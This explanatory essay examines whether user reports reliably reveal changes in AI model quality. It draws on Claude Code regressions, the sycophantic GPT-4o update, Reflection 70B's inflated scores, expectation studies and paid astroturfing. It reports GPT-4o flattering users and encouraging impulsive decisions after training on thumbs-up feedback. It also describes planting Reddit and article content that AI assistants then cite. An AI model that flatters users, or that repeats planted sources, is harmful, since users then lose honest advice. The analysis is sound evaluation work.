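On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium was slightly less intelligent and much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

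On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming cheaper. A bug caused it to keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

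On 16 April, when Anthropic released its Opus 4.7 model, it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own. The line was an instruction to write at most 25 words between actions, and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested internally for several weeks and found no harm, but it removed the line on 20 April.

By then the complaints had reached the national business press. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis on the code-hosting site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to the analysis, Claude used to read several files before making a change, but had begun editing almost at once and making more mistakes. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had set effort to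 the maximum and still got sloppy work. The lower default effort setting can't explain his trouble, though the deletion bug might.

Anthropic began investigating such reports in early March. At first it struggled to tell them apart from the usual praise and complaints, and neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

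The deletion bug shows how a fault can affect many users but few tests. It appeared only in sessions resumed after an hour away, so an automated test that starts each problem in a fresh session would never trigger it. Willison (2026) had 11 such "stale" sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he did more of his prompting in them than in new ones. Anthropic's engineers also missed the bug when they tried the public version, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed it in most sessions.

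None of the three changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model directly. A benchmark run through the API could have produced the same score all spring. That score would have been accurate for the model, but programmers were using the model inside a product that had got worse.

It is hard to say how much quality fell. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the word limits for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but that doesn't measure the whole decline. Kennedy's team measured a 47% fall in code quality by its own count of defects, security problems and finished tasks. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.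 A one-point gap between two different models is little or no evidence of a decline.

The 3% drop also weakens the contrast between users and tests. A test could detect the harm from the word limits, but Anthropic had not run it before the release. In this case, users contributed by giving the company a reason to look further.

### Symptoms and causes

Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Laurenzo's analysis linked it to a reduction in the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that one change she cited hid the reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Her analysis also dated the shift in behaviour to late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later confirmed, so either the dates are wrong or the company's explanation is incomplete.

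Many users suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose to save computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. But it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence when it changed the effort setting, and gave speed as the main reason.

Detailed reports were much more useful than general ones such as "Claude is dumb this week." One user sent five session IDs, and Cherny, again as bcherny, read the transcripts. The user's effort setting had been high throughout, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had made up facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, on exactly the turns where it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think at each turn.

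Anthropic credits the people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the problems. A company with angry customers has reason to thank them generously. But to give that credit it also had to admit that its own checks had failed, which it had no obvious reason to invent. (How much extra weight a reader should give to reproducible reports is a question for the section on weighting sources.)

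### The same company, seven months earlier

Much the same thing had happened in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that run its models:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
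- Code released at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made the model discard the most probable next word.

Here too, the company first took the complaints for normal variation. It said its evaluations missed what users were describing because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that nobody had reported, so they could not simply look at the bad answers. These limits give some support to the premise that users' tasks are private, and they show that privacy makes faults harder to investigate.

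A rough calculation shows why a benchmark would struggle to detect the misrouting. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which is equivalent to four problems on a 500-problem benchmark. A model that solves 60% of problems would normally get two or three of those four right. Missing them all would lower its score by about half a point, well within the standard error of 2.2 points. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouting affected 16% of requests, equivalent to 80 problems. If the model missed half of the 48 it would normally solve, its score would fall by 4.8 points, just enough to notice for anyone who ran the benchmark during that hour.

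If a model receives a million requests a day, misrouting 0.8% of them affects 8,000. The system also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so the bad requests were concentrated among certain users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and a few got one bad answer after another while their colleagues noticed nothing. Users' reports therefore contradicted each other, though many of them were true.

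Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to how the system spread its load sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not connect the two at first. Later, users' complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched the symptoms of the compiler bug closely enough that Anthropic undid the related change on that model too.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. Its evaluations still missed the problems that appeared the following spring, which came from a different part of the product.

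### An update that users liked

In both Anthropic cases, users complained about problems that the tests had missed. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 was more mixed, because one kind of user opinion helped cause a fault that another kind exposed.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release didn't stop it.

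Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the staff who try out each model by hand, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users who had liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

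That part of the story favours informal judgement, although the people who noticed were experienced professionals, not members of the public. But the way OpenAI trained the model is evidence against it. In reinforcement learning, a lab scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

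OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, which made approval a worse guide to whether the model was helping. As a result, the model looked better in A/B tests than it was, without OpenAI needing to train on every user's tasks. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this, but the effect on the tests was the same as if they had.

The public did complain within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users who found the new version overly obsequious. A thumbs-up records how one answer felt at the time, and being told that your plan is brilliant feels good. People who post after a weekend with the same model have had time to notice that it praises all their plans. This is a reason to trust considered reports over quick votes, including Arena's, but a limited one, because the April version flattered users so heavily that people made fun of it. If a lab made its model only a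 little more flattering, many users might like it better and say so on Reddit in good faith.

OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it makes no similar claim about a thumbs-up. With written reports too, readers probably learn more from an honest complaint that names a failure than from praise.

### Scores that outsiders could not reproduce

In the cases above, the company confirmed what users suspected. In September 2024, outsiders checked Reflection 70B against its developer's announcement.

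Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, fine-tuned Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 70B and announced the result as the world's top open-source model. VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world* (2024) repeated the claim, along with benchmark scores that rivalled those of the best commercial models. The model's demonstration page suggested prompts, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Visitors who used them were testing the model on tasks the seller had picked, rather than on private ones.

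Doubts about Reflection 70B began almost at once. Its announced score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 99.2%. People found this suspicious because, as DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* explains, some of the test's official answers are wrong, so a model could score above 99% only by giving the same wrong answers.

Then people ran the model themselves. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the public version did worse than the Llama model it was built on, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave selected testers access to a privately hosted version. The firm then reported that the private version was impressive but fell short of the announced scores, and that it could not verify which model it was testing,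 in a statement reposted by the user Enigrand on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*). A newer public release again did much worse. Users also found signs that the hosted version sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised within days.

A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published his own investigation. He blamed a bug in the scoring code and lowered the GSM8K score from 99.2% to 95.22% and the score on MATH, a harder maths test, from 79.7% to 70.8%, according to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024). Two other scores rose slightly. Chaudhary also denied that the service had ever used Claude. Some Reddit users weren't convinced, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model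 that would fit the explanation.

Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, was delighted that so many people had tried to reproduce the results, and rightly called it "science acting correctly". The outsiders caught the false score mostly by rerunning the benchmarks, and their impressions played a smaller part. They could do this because Shumer had publicly released the model's weights, the numbers that define it. When a company doesn't release its weights, outsiders can still rerun a public test through its API, but they have to trust that the API gives them the model the company advertised.

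Early impressions might even have helped Reflection for a while. The blogger Iaso, writing about the affair, says a placebo effect always makes first reactions to a new model too favourable.

### Noticing a decline and ranking two models

The people who complained about Claude Code and GPT-4o already knew the product, which makes a decline much easier to notice. Suppose a programmer gives a familiar model 100 tasks a week and usually sees about 10 failures, but one week she sees 20. If her tasks were no harder than usual and the failures were independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more failures only about once in 500 weeks. She therefore has good reason to think something changed, even if she doesn't know what.

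Her readers have less reason to think the model has changed. Among 100,000 such users of an unchanged model, about 200 will have a week that bad by chance, and any of them may post about it. So Anthropic had reason to take the complaints for ordinary variation at first. An outsider should be persuaded by a rise in such reports above their usual level, or by several users independently describing the same odd symptom, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

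The confirmed cases are famous because a company found a cause, so they also can't show how often such complaints are right. Other waves of complaints, covered in the next section, never got a confirmed explanation. The confirmed cases are also weak evidence about how hard user reports are to fake, because as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to fake the complaints about Claude Code.

Ranking two new models is harder. Suppose a user tries ten tasks on each of two models, the imaginary Heron, which succeeds on 90% of her tasks, and a rival, which succeeds on 80%. This is the same gap as between the programmer's good and bad weeks. If luck affects the two models independently, the rival will come out ahead about 16% of the time and tie another 21%. More than a third of such users, reporting honestly, would therefore not say that Heron is better. The user also has no baseline for either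 model, and she may phrase her prompts in a way that suits one of them. Nearly all reports in the week of a launch, when readers most want to know which model to choose, are of this kind.

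## How honest reports go wrong

Users misjudge models even when nobody is trying to mislead them, partly because a model's answers vary by chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then, as Anthropic explains, picks one at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same prompt well one day and badly the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which the same version of a model was asked the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The experimenters had turned the randomness down almost to zero, so ordinary users probably see more variation.

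Such errors tend to cancel out across many users. But expectation and self-selection often skew reports in the same direction, so reading more of them doesn't remove the bias.

### One model under two names

Someone who reviews a model on Reddit knows its name and has usually read about it first. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had 162 people each read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then use one of six GPT and Claude models. For a third of the participants, the page was accurate. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they got (GPT-5, say, before using GPT-3.5), and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone used their model to recreate a picture, draft a job application and turn letters such as BLMPF into a funny phrase.

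Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The researchers couldn't oversell the strongest models or undersell the weakest, so the undersold group had better models on average but still rated them lower. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, and the label made no detectable difference to it.

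The researchers also report that people's opinions changed with whether the model met their expectations, not with how good their work was. The finding about work quality is less secure, because GPT-5 graded the work and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Grades that noisy could hide a real relationship between work quality and opinions. Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to Arena's leaderboard, but votes there are blind, so the warning applies much more directly to Reddit.

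In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. In the group that also saw energy labels, 68 of 173 people chose the more energy-efficient three-star model, and they rated its quality lower than the others rated the five-star one (a median of 5.00 against 5.33). Because participants chose their own label, the two sets of raters may have differed from the start. Morabito and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning labels at random.

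Telling people to expect less might not help much. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told one group that an AI would adapt the screen to improve their performance in a letter-recognition task, and told another group that it would worsen their performance. The AI was fake. Both groups expected to do well with it, and did slightly better than without it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), which also used a fake system, participants still believed after using it that it had helped, although their measured performance was no better. They also didn't check whether it worked.

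### Developers who felt faster

Experienced professionals can misjudge AI tools even on work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed or barred AI on each task at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

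The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that AI had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The 19% comes largely from the developers' own records of how long each task took. They could say how long they had spent on a bug, but they did each task only once, so they had to estimate how long it would have taken with AI instead of without it, or the reverse. Anyone who writes that a model doubled her speed also has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

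The developers used early-2025 tools on mature projects they knew very well, so the slowdown may not apply to other work or to today's models. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut completion time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so both include zero.

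METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI were declining to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it for $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, and is redesigning the experiment, possibly as a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay. The slowdown in the first trial is therefore no longer a good guide to current tools, but nobody has shown that developers have become better at judging their own speed.

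A survey METR (2026) published in May gives some reason for doubt. Its 349 technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI, at the median. When asked about the value of their work, they reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Both answers could be right, since people may use AI to quickly build things that weren't worth building before. But METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

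### Who posts

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey took part. Forum reports also come only from the users who choose to respond, and nobody knows how many stay silent. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are happy with Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and 100 are unhappy. If 1% of the happy users and 10% of the unhappy ones post about it, the forum gets 9 favourable reports and 10 complaints. Every report is honest, but opinion looks evenly divided about a model that 90% of its users like. In a forum for Heron enthusiasts, the reports could easily make the model look more popular than it is.

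OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how hard it is to correct for this. Within hours, users filled forums with complaints that the new model was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o a day after retiring it. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models' answers blind. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

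The people who posted their blind results had selected themselves, as the angry users had, so their results aren't good evidence that the angry users were a vocal minority. The developer had also told both models to give short answers without formatting, so that voters couldn't recognise them. This removed much of the difference behind one widely shared complaint, that GPT-5 replied with a single curt sentence where the older model would have written a warm paragraph.

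### Models that are better than their users

The general view at that launch was also that GPT-5 was weak. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that three months later he preferred its programming version, GPT-5-Codex, to its rivals for coding tasks that a model carries out by itself. He thinks such judgements take months because users have to work on a hard problem themselves before they can tell whether the model's solution is good.

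Goedecke adds that a user may be unable to see progress beyond her own ability, and gives chess as an example. He is not a strong player and would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. If he could have judged chess programs only by playing them, he would have seen them improve until they beat him every time and then noticed no further progress, even though modern programs have about twice the rating of those early ones. Likewise, if two models both answer a user's questions too well for her to criticise, she may honestly report that the new one is no better.

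This should matter less where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A programmer can run a program she couldn't have written, and a poor chess player can have two chess programs play each other. It matters more for legal advice or a summary of medical research, where a user may never find out which answer was wrong.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

People can also change their minds about a model that has stayed the same, because its faults become more noticeable once the novelty wears off. In 2023 this was a popular explanation for complaints about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a Hacker News thread that collected 947 points, behnamoh wrote that GPT-4 had become faster but produced buggier code and shallower answers. Some users suspected OpenAI of saving money. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president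 quoted by VentureBeat, denied that GPT-4 had got dumber and suggested that people notice more problems when they use it more heavily. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off.

That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI had kept available to developers. Gizmodo reported the most startling result, that GPT-4 had gone from recognising prime numbers nearly every time to recognising them 2.4% of the time.

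The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always said they were prime, while the June version nearly always said they were not prime. Both versions were mostly guessing, and the change in their usual guess had looked like a collapse in ability. The study's programming test had a similar flaw, because it marked the June version down for adding extra text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

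Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. But about two thirds of the non-primes in the range they used, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers non-prime and everything else prime would score about 84%. The March version could therefore have got its score with very little arithmetic, though this doesn't prove that it did. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts.

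GPT-4's behaviour had changed. When asked to reason step by step about primes, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just its answer. The June version did better on some other tasks, such as questions that require combining several facts. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost ability. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can feel much like a loss of ability to a user whose carefully worded prompts stop working.

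Some of the people complaining in 2023 may therefore have been right that GPT-4 was working worse for them. The study didn't support their claim that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues weren't suggesting this. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a similar dispute over Claude, in which some users guessed that Anthropic wanted the computing power for its Mythos model. Anthropic denied this.

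### Complaints that nobody confirms

Anthropic eventually confirmed faults behind the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026, but many investigations end less clearly. In October 2025, OpenAI had a team of engineers spend a week looking for the cause of complaints about Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that they found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

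They did find several smaller ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to save space, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI advised them to keep their setups simple. A programmer could have got worse results because she had changed how she used Codex, and honestly reported that Codex itself had changed.

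The confirmed cases are a poor guide to how often users are right. Suppose five out of 20 waves of complaints reflect real faults, and the company publicly explains four of those. People will remember those four and mostly forget the other 16. They may conclude that complaints are nearly always justified, although only a quarter were. The true proportion is unknown. When Anthropic confirmed one of its 2025 faults, Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

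An unconfirmed complaint can still be correct. In January 2026 an outside developer, johnzfitch, reported a fault in Codex in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault had been there since a release on 1 October, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The developer says that the report included the cause, steps to reproduce the fault and measurements, and that OpenAI fixed it within days.

### When 100 reports count as nine

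A large number of reports would be more convincing if their writers had formed their opinions independently. But many have read the same launch post, tried the same popular prompts and kept the same default settings. They also read each other's comments, and the visible votes on those comments can influence them further, as a later section explains.

The effective sample size is the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the ones a reader actually has. If n reports each have the same variance σ², and any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is

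σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent reports has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 reports and a correlation of 0.1, m is 100/10.9, or about 9. Collecting more reports hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. A thousand reports would raise it only to 9.9. The 0.1 is only an assumption, but even a small correlation makes a large set of reports much less informative.

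For example, suppose that 60 out of 100 users prefer Heron to its rival. If their preferences are independent, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result is two standard errors above an even split, which is fairly good evidence of a real preference. With an effective sample size of 9, the standard error is more than 16 points, and the same result could easily occur even if users in general were evenly split.

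The formula covers only random error around the right answer. If the people who post are unrepresentative, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate of what those people think.

### A blind test on one's own tasks

Someone choosing between two models can avoid many of these problems by comparing them blind on her own work:

1. Collect somewhat more than 20 varied tasks from past work before trying either model. Twenty versions of the same bug would be highly correlated.
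2. Give each task to both models in new sessions, with the same wording and the settings she would normally use.
3. Ask a friend, or write a short script, to remove the models' names and put each pair of answers in random order.
4. Check whatever can be checked, for instance by running the code, and then choose the better answer in each pair.
5. Look up the names only after judging every pair.

A sign test shows whether the result could easily be luck. It leaves out ties and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided. With 20 decided pairs, 21,700 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of wins and losses contain 15 or more wins for Heron, a probability of 0.021. Including equally lopsided results for the rival gives a two-sided probability of 0.041, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Fourteen wins give 0.115, so Heron needs at least 15. The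 user should fix the number of pairs in advance, because stopping as soon as one model is far enough ahead makes a lucky result more likely.

With twenty pairs, the user can reliably detect only a large difference. If she would prefer Heron's answer on 80% of her tasks in the long run, Heron has about an 80% chance of winning at least 15 of the 20. If she would prefer it on 70%, the chance is only 42%, and she would need about 50 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. A 12–8 result doesn't show that the models are equally good. It may mean the choice matters less than the launch posts suggested, or that she needs more tasks.

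The test is blind only if she can't recognise the models. Removing headings and bold type helps, but it also removes something she may care about, as with the GPT-5 website. She can note the pairs in which she thinks she recognised a model and check whether the result changes without them.

It is much harder to hide a model's name from a programmer who works with the model for hours. She can still toss a coin before each task to choose a model, much as METR randomly decided whether its developers could use AI. Since she will know which model she is using, she should record results that her expectations are less likely to distort, such as how long each task took and whether the code passed its tests.

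## How reports and votes are faked, and what it costs

The reports in the last section were sincere, but a company can also buy praise from sellers who openly advertise their prices.

### What is for sale

Most large sites text a code to each new user to confirm that someone with a phone is opening the account. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts, and charge a fee for each one. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues studied this market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), using an index of the fees. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025, compared with $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. SIM cards in Japan are expensive and subject to photo ID rules.

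Some verifications fail, so a working account costs more than this. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% with another. At 21%, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per working account, which still costs only about $1.25 at the average American price.

A day-old account looks suspicious, so established ones are also sold. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157. The asking prices totaled more than $64 million, an average of nearly $1,700 per account, so a minority must have been very expensive. The accounts were all on X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok or YouTube, where a buyer is often paying for an audience. An old Reddit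 account with no followers could cost much less.

A buyer who only wants a few comments doesn't need to own any accounts. In September 2026, Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, recorded a price list that offered one Reddit comment for $9.99, ten for $89.99 and 100 for $699.99, all from what the seller called "real, aged accounts". (Vijeh runs a website for knife collectors and was looking for paid recommendations in knife forums. He found that a few accounts wrote a surprisingly large share of the brand mentions, but could not tell whether anyone had paid them.)

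Comments are far cheaper on other sites than on Reddit. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested several social networks for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga. They paid €121 for 17,442 comments on adverts they had placed themselves, or less than one euro cent each. The Reddit comments cost roughly a thousand times as much. I suspect most of the difference is because a comment about how a model handled somebody's database has to fit the conversation and stay up, while a bot can post "great video!" under anything.

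Votes are cheap too. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a price of $0.02 per upvote and estimates that about 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote. The price comes from a single seller's website, which is poor evidence of what buyers actually receive.

### Campaigns that people have found

Many of the campaigns documented in 2026 targeted chatbots as well as people. When someone asks a chatbot which product to buy, it often searches the web and repeats what it finds, so a planted comment can reach people who never open Reddit. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

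*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. The moderators said companies selling these products were planting posts there for chatbots to pick up. One moderator said the suspicious accounts had ordinary-looking histories and slipped brand names into busy threads. Reddit replied that it uses human review and automated systems to find manipulation (Love, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*).

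A marketer described the same business in *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. She said ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit later removed some of them, so she kept posting to make sure there was always something new to cite. She also said that some clients in niche industries had been cited after creating and moderating their own subreddits. This puts advertisers in charge of moderation, one of Reddit's main defences against planted posts.

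The most thoroughly documented operation is Chinese. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, invented a company and paid a GEO firm for two articles promoting it. They looked up what other brands the publishing accounts had promoted, then searched for those brand names to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as copying another account's titles or promoting a brand within a day of at least two others. They found 1,985 such accounts, with 466,357 promotional articles. Apart from the two they ordered, they inferred that the articles were paid for. In a manual check, about 92% of the accounts they had counted did belong to the network.

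They then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the shopping questions that the articles seemed designed to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. On eight of the assistants, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories.

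These figures would be much lower for questions chosen at random, and the assistants might have named some of the clients anyway. An odd phrase in one assistant's answers is better evidence that the articles had an effect. When asked to rank road bikes, Baidu's Wenxin described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts, with one of the network's clients as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The network's accounts on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had a median of nine followers, so they did not need a large audience to be cited.

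Many campaigns are less careful. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines coordinated Chinese-language posting on Japanese-language X, most of it commercial and crudely automated. X had suspended 96.79% of the 734,173 accounts by the time the researchers checked. But crude campaigns are the easiest for researchers to find, so this suspension rate is weak evidence of how long a careful campaign would last.

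The benefit of planting comments can also change suddenly. In August 2026, Willison passed on a report from the tracking service Promptwatch that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit in its searches. He couldn't establish whether OpenAI had instructed it to do so. If the change lasts, a planted Reddit comment will reach fewer people through ChatGPT, but people who read the thread will still see it.

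### What Reddit catches

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 automated accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts, according to a policy statement by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, that PPC Land (2026) reported in March. In June, Huffman said Reddit blocks up to 23 million views of spam a day and cancels nearly two million inauthentic votes (PPC Land, *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*, 2026). Reddit's automated systems also caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year.

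These figures show that Reddit is making an effort, but not what share of the spam it catches. Catching 25,000 items a day would remove nearly all the spam if spammers post 26,000, but only a quarter of it if they post 100,000. Reddit also says that users saw 20% less spam, which The Star reports as a fall from a year earlier and Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports as a fall from the previous three months. Either way, Reddit can only measure exposure to spam that it has recognised at some point.

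Volunteer moderators made over 52% of the removals of posts and comments on Reddit in the second half of 2025. Some complained that operators of fake accounts were exploiting a new setting that hides an account's posting history. The setting doesn't affect Reddit's automated systems, but people often rely on posting history to judge a suspicious comment.

Reddit asks users to prove they are human only if their accounts behave like programs. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, also declined to restrict AI-written text across the site and left that decision to each community. A person paid a few dollars to paste AI-written praise into a thread by hand would pass the check.

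### Has anyone done this for an AI model?

There is little public evidence of paid posting about large language models. The campaigns above promoted products such as peptides and bicycles. The closest case is an older one. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a service that automatically wrote Reddit replies promoting its customers' products. One of its sample replies promoted a small company's text-to-voice program, which is a very different product from a ChatGPT competitor. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the service's founder presented as examples.

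The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody buys favourable comments about AI models. The moderators of r/biohackers noticed a flood of posts about a few commercial products, but people come to a forum about an AI model to read praise for it, so ten extra favourable comments during a launch would be hard to notice. But labs have less need to buy comments than the seller of an obscure supplement does. A new model from a famous lab gets thousands of comments for free, and the lab would be badly embarrassed if somebody traced paid ones back to it.

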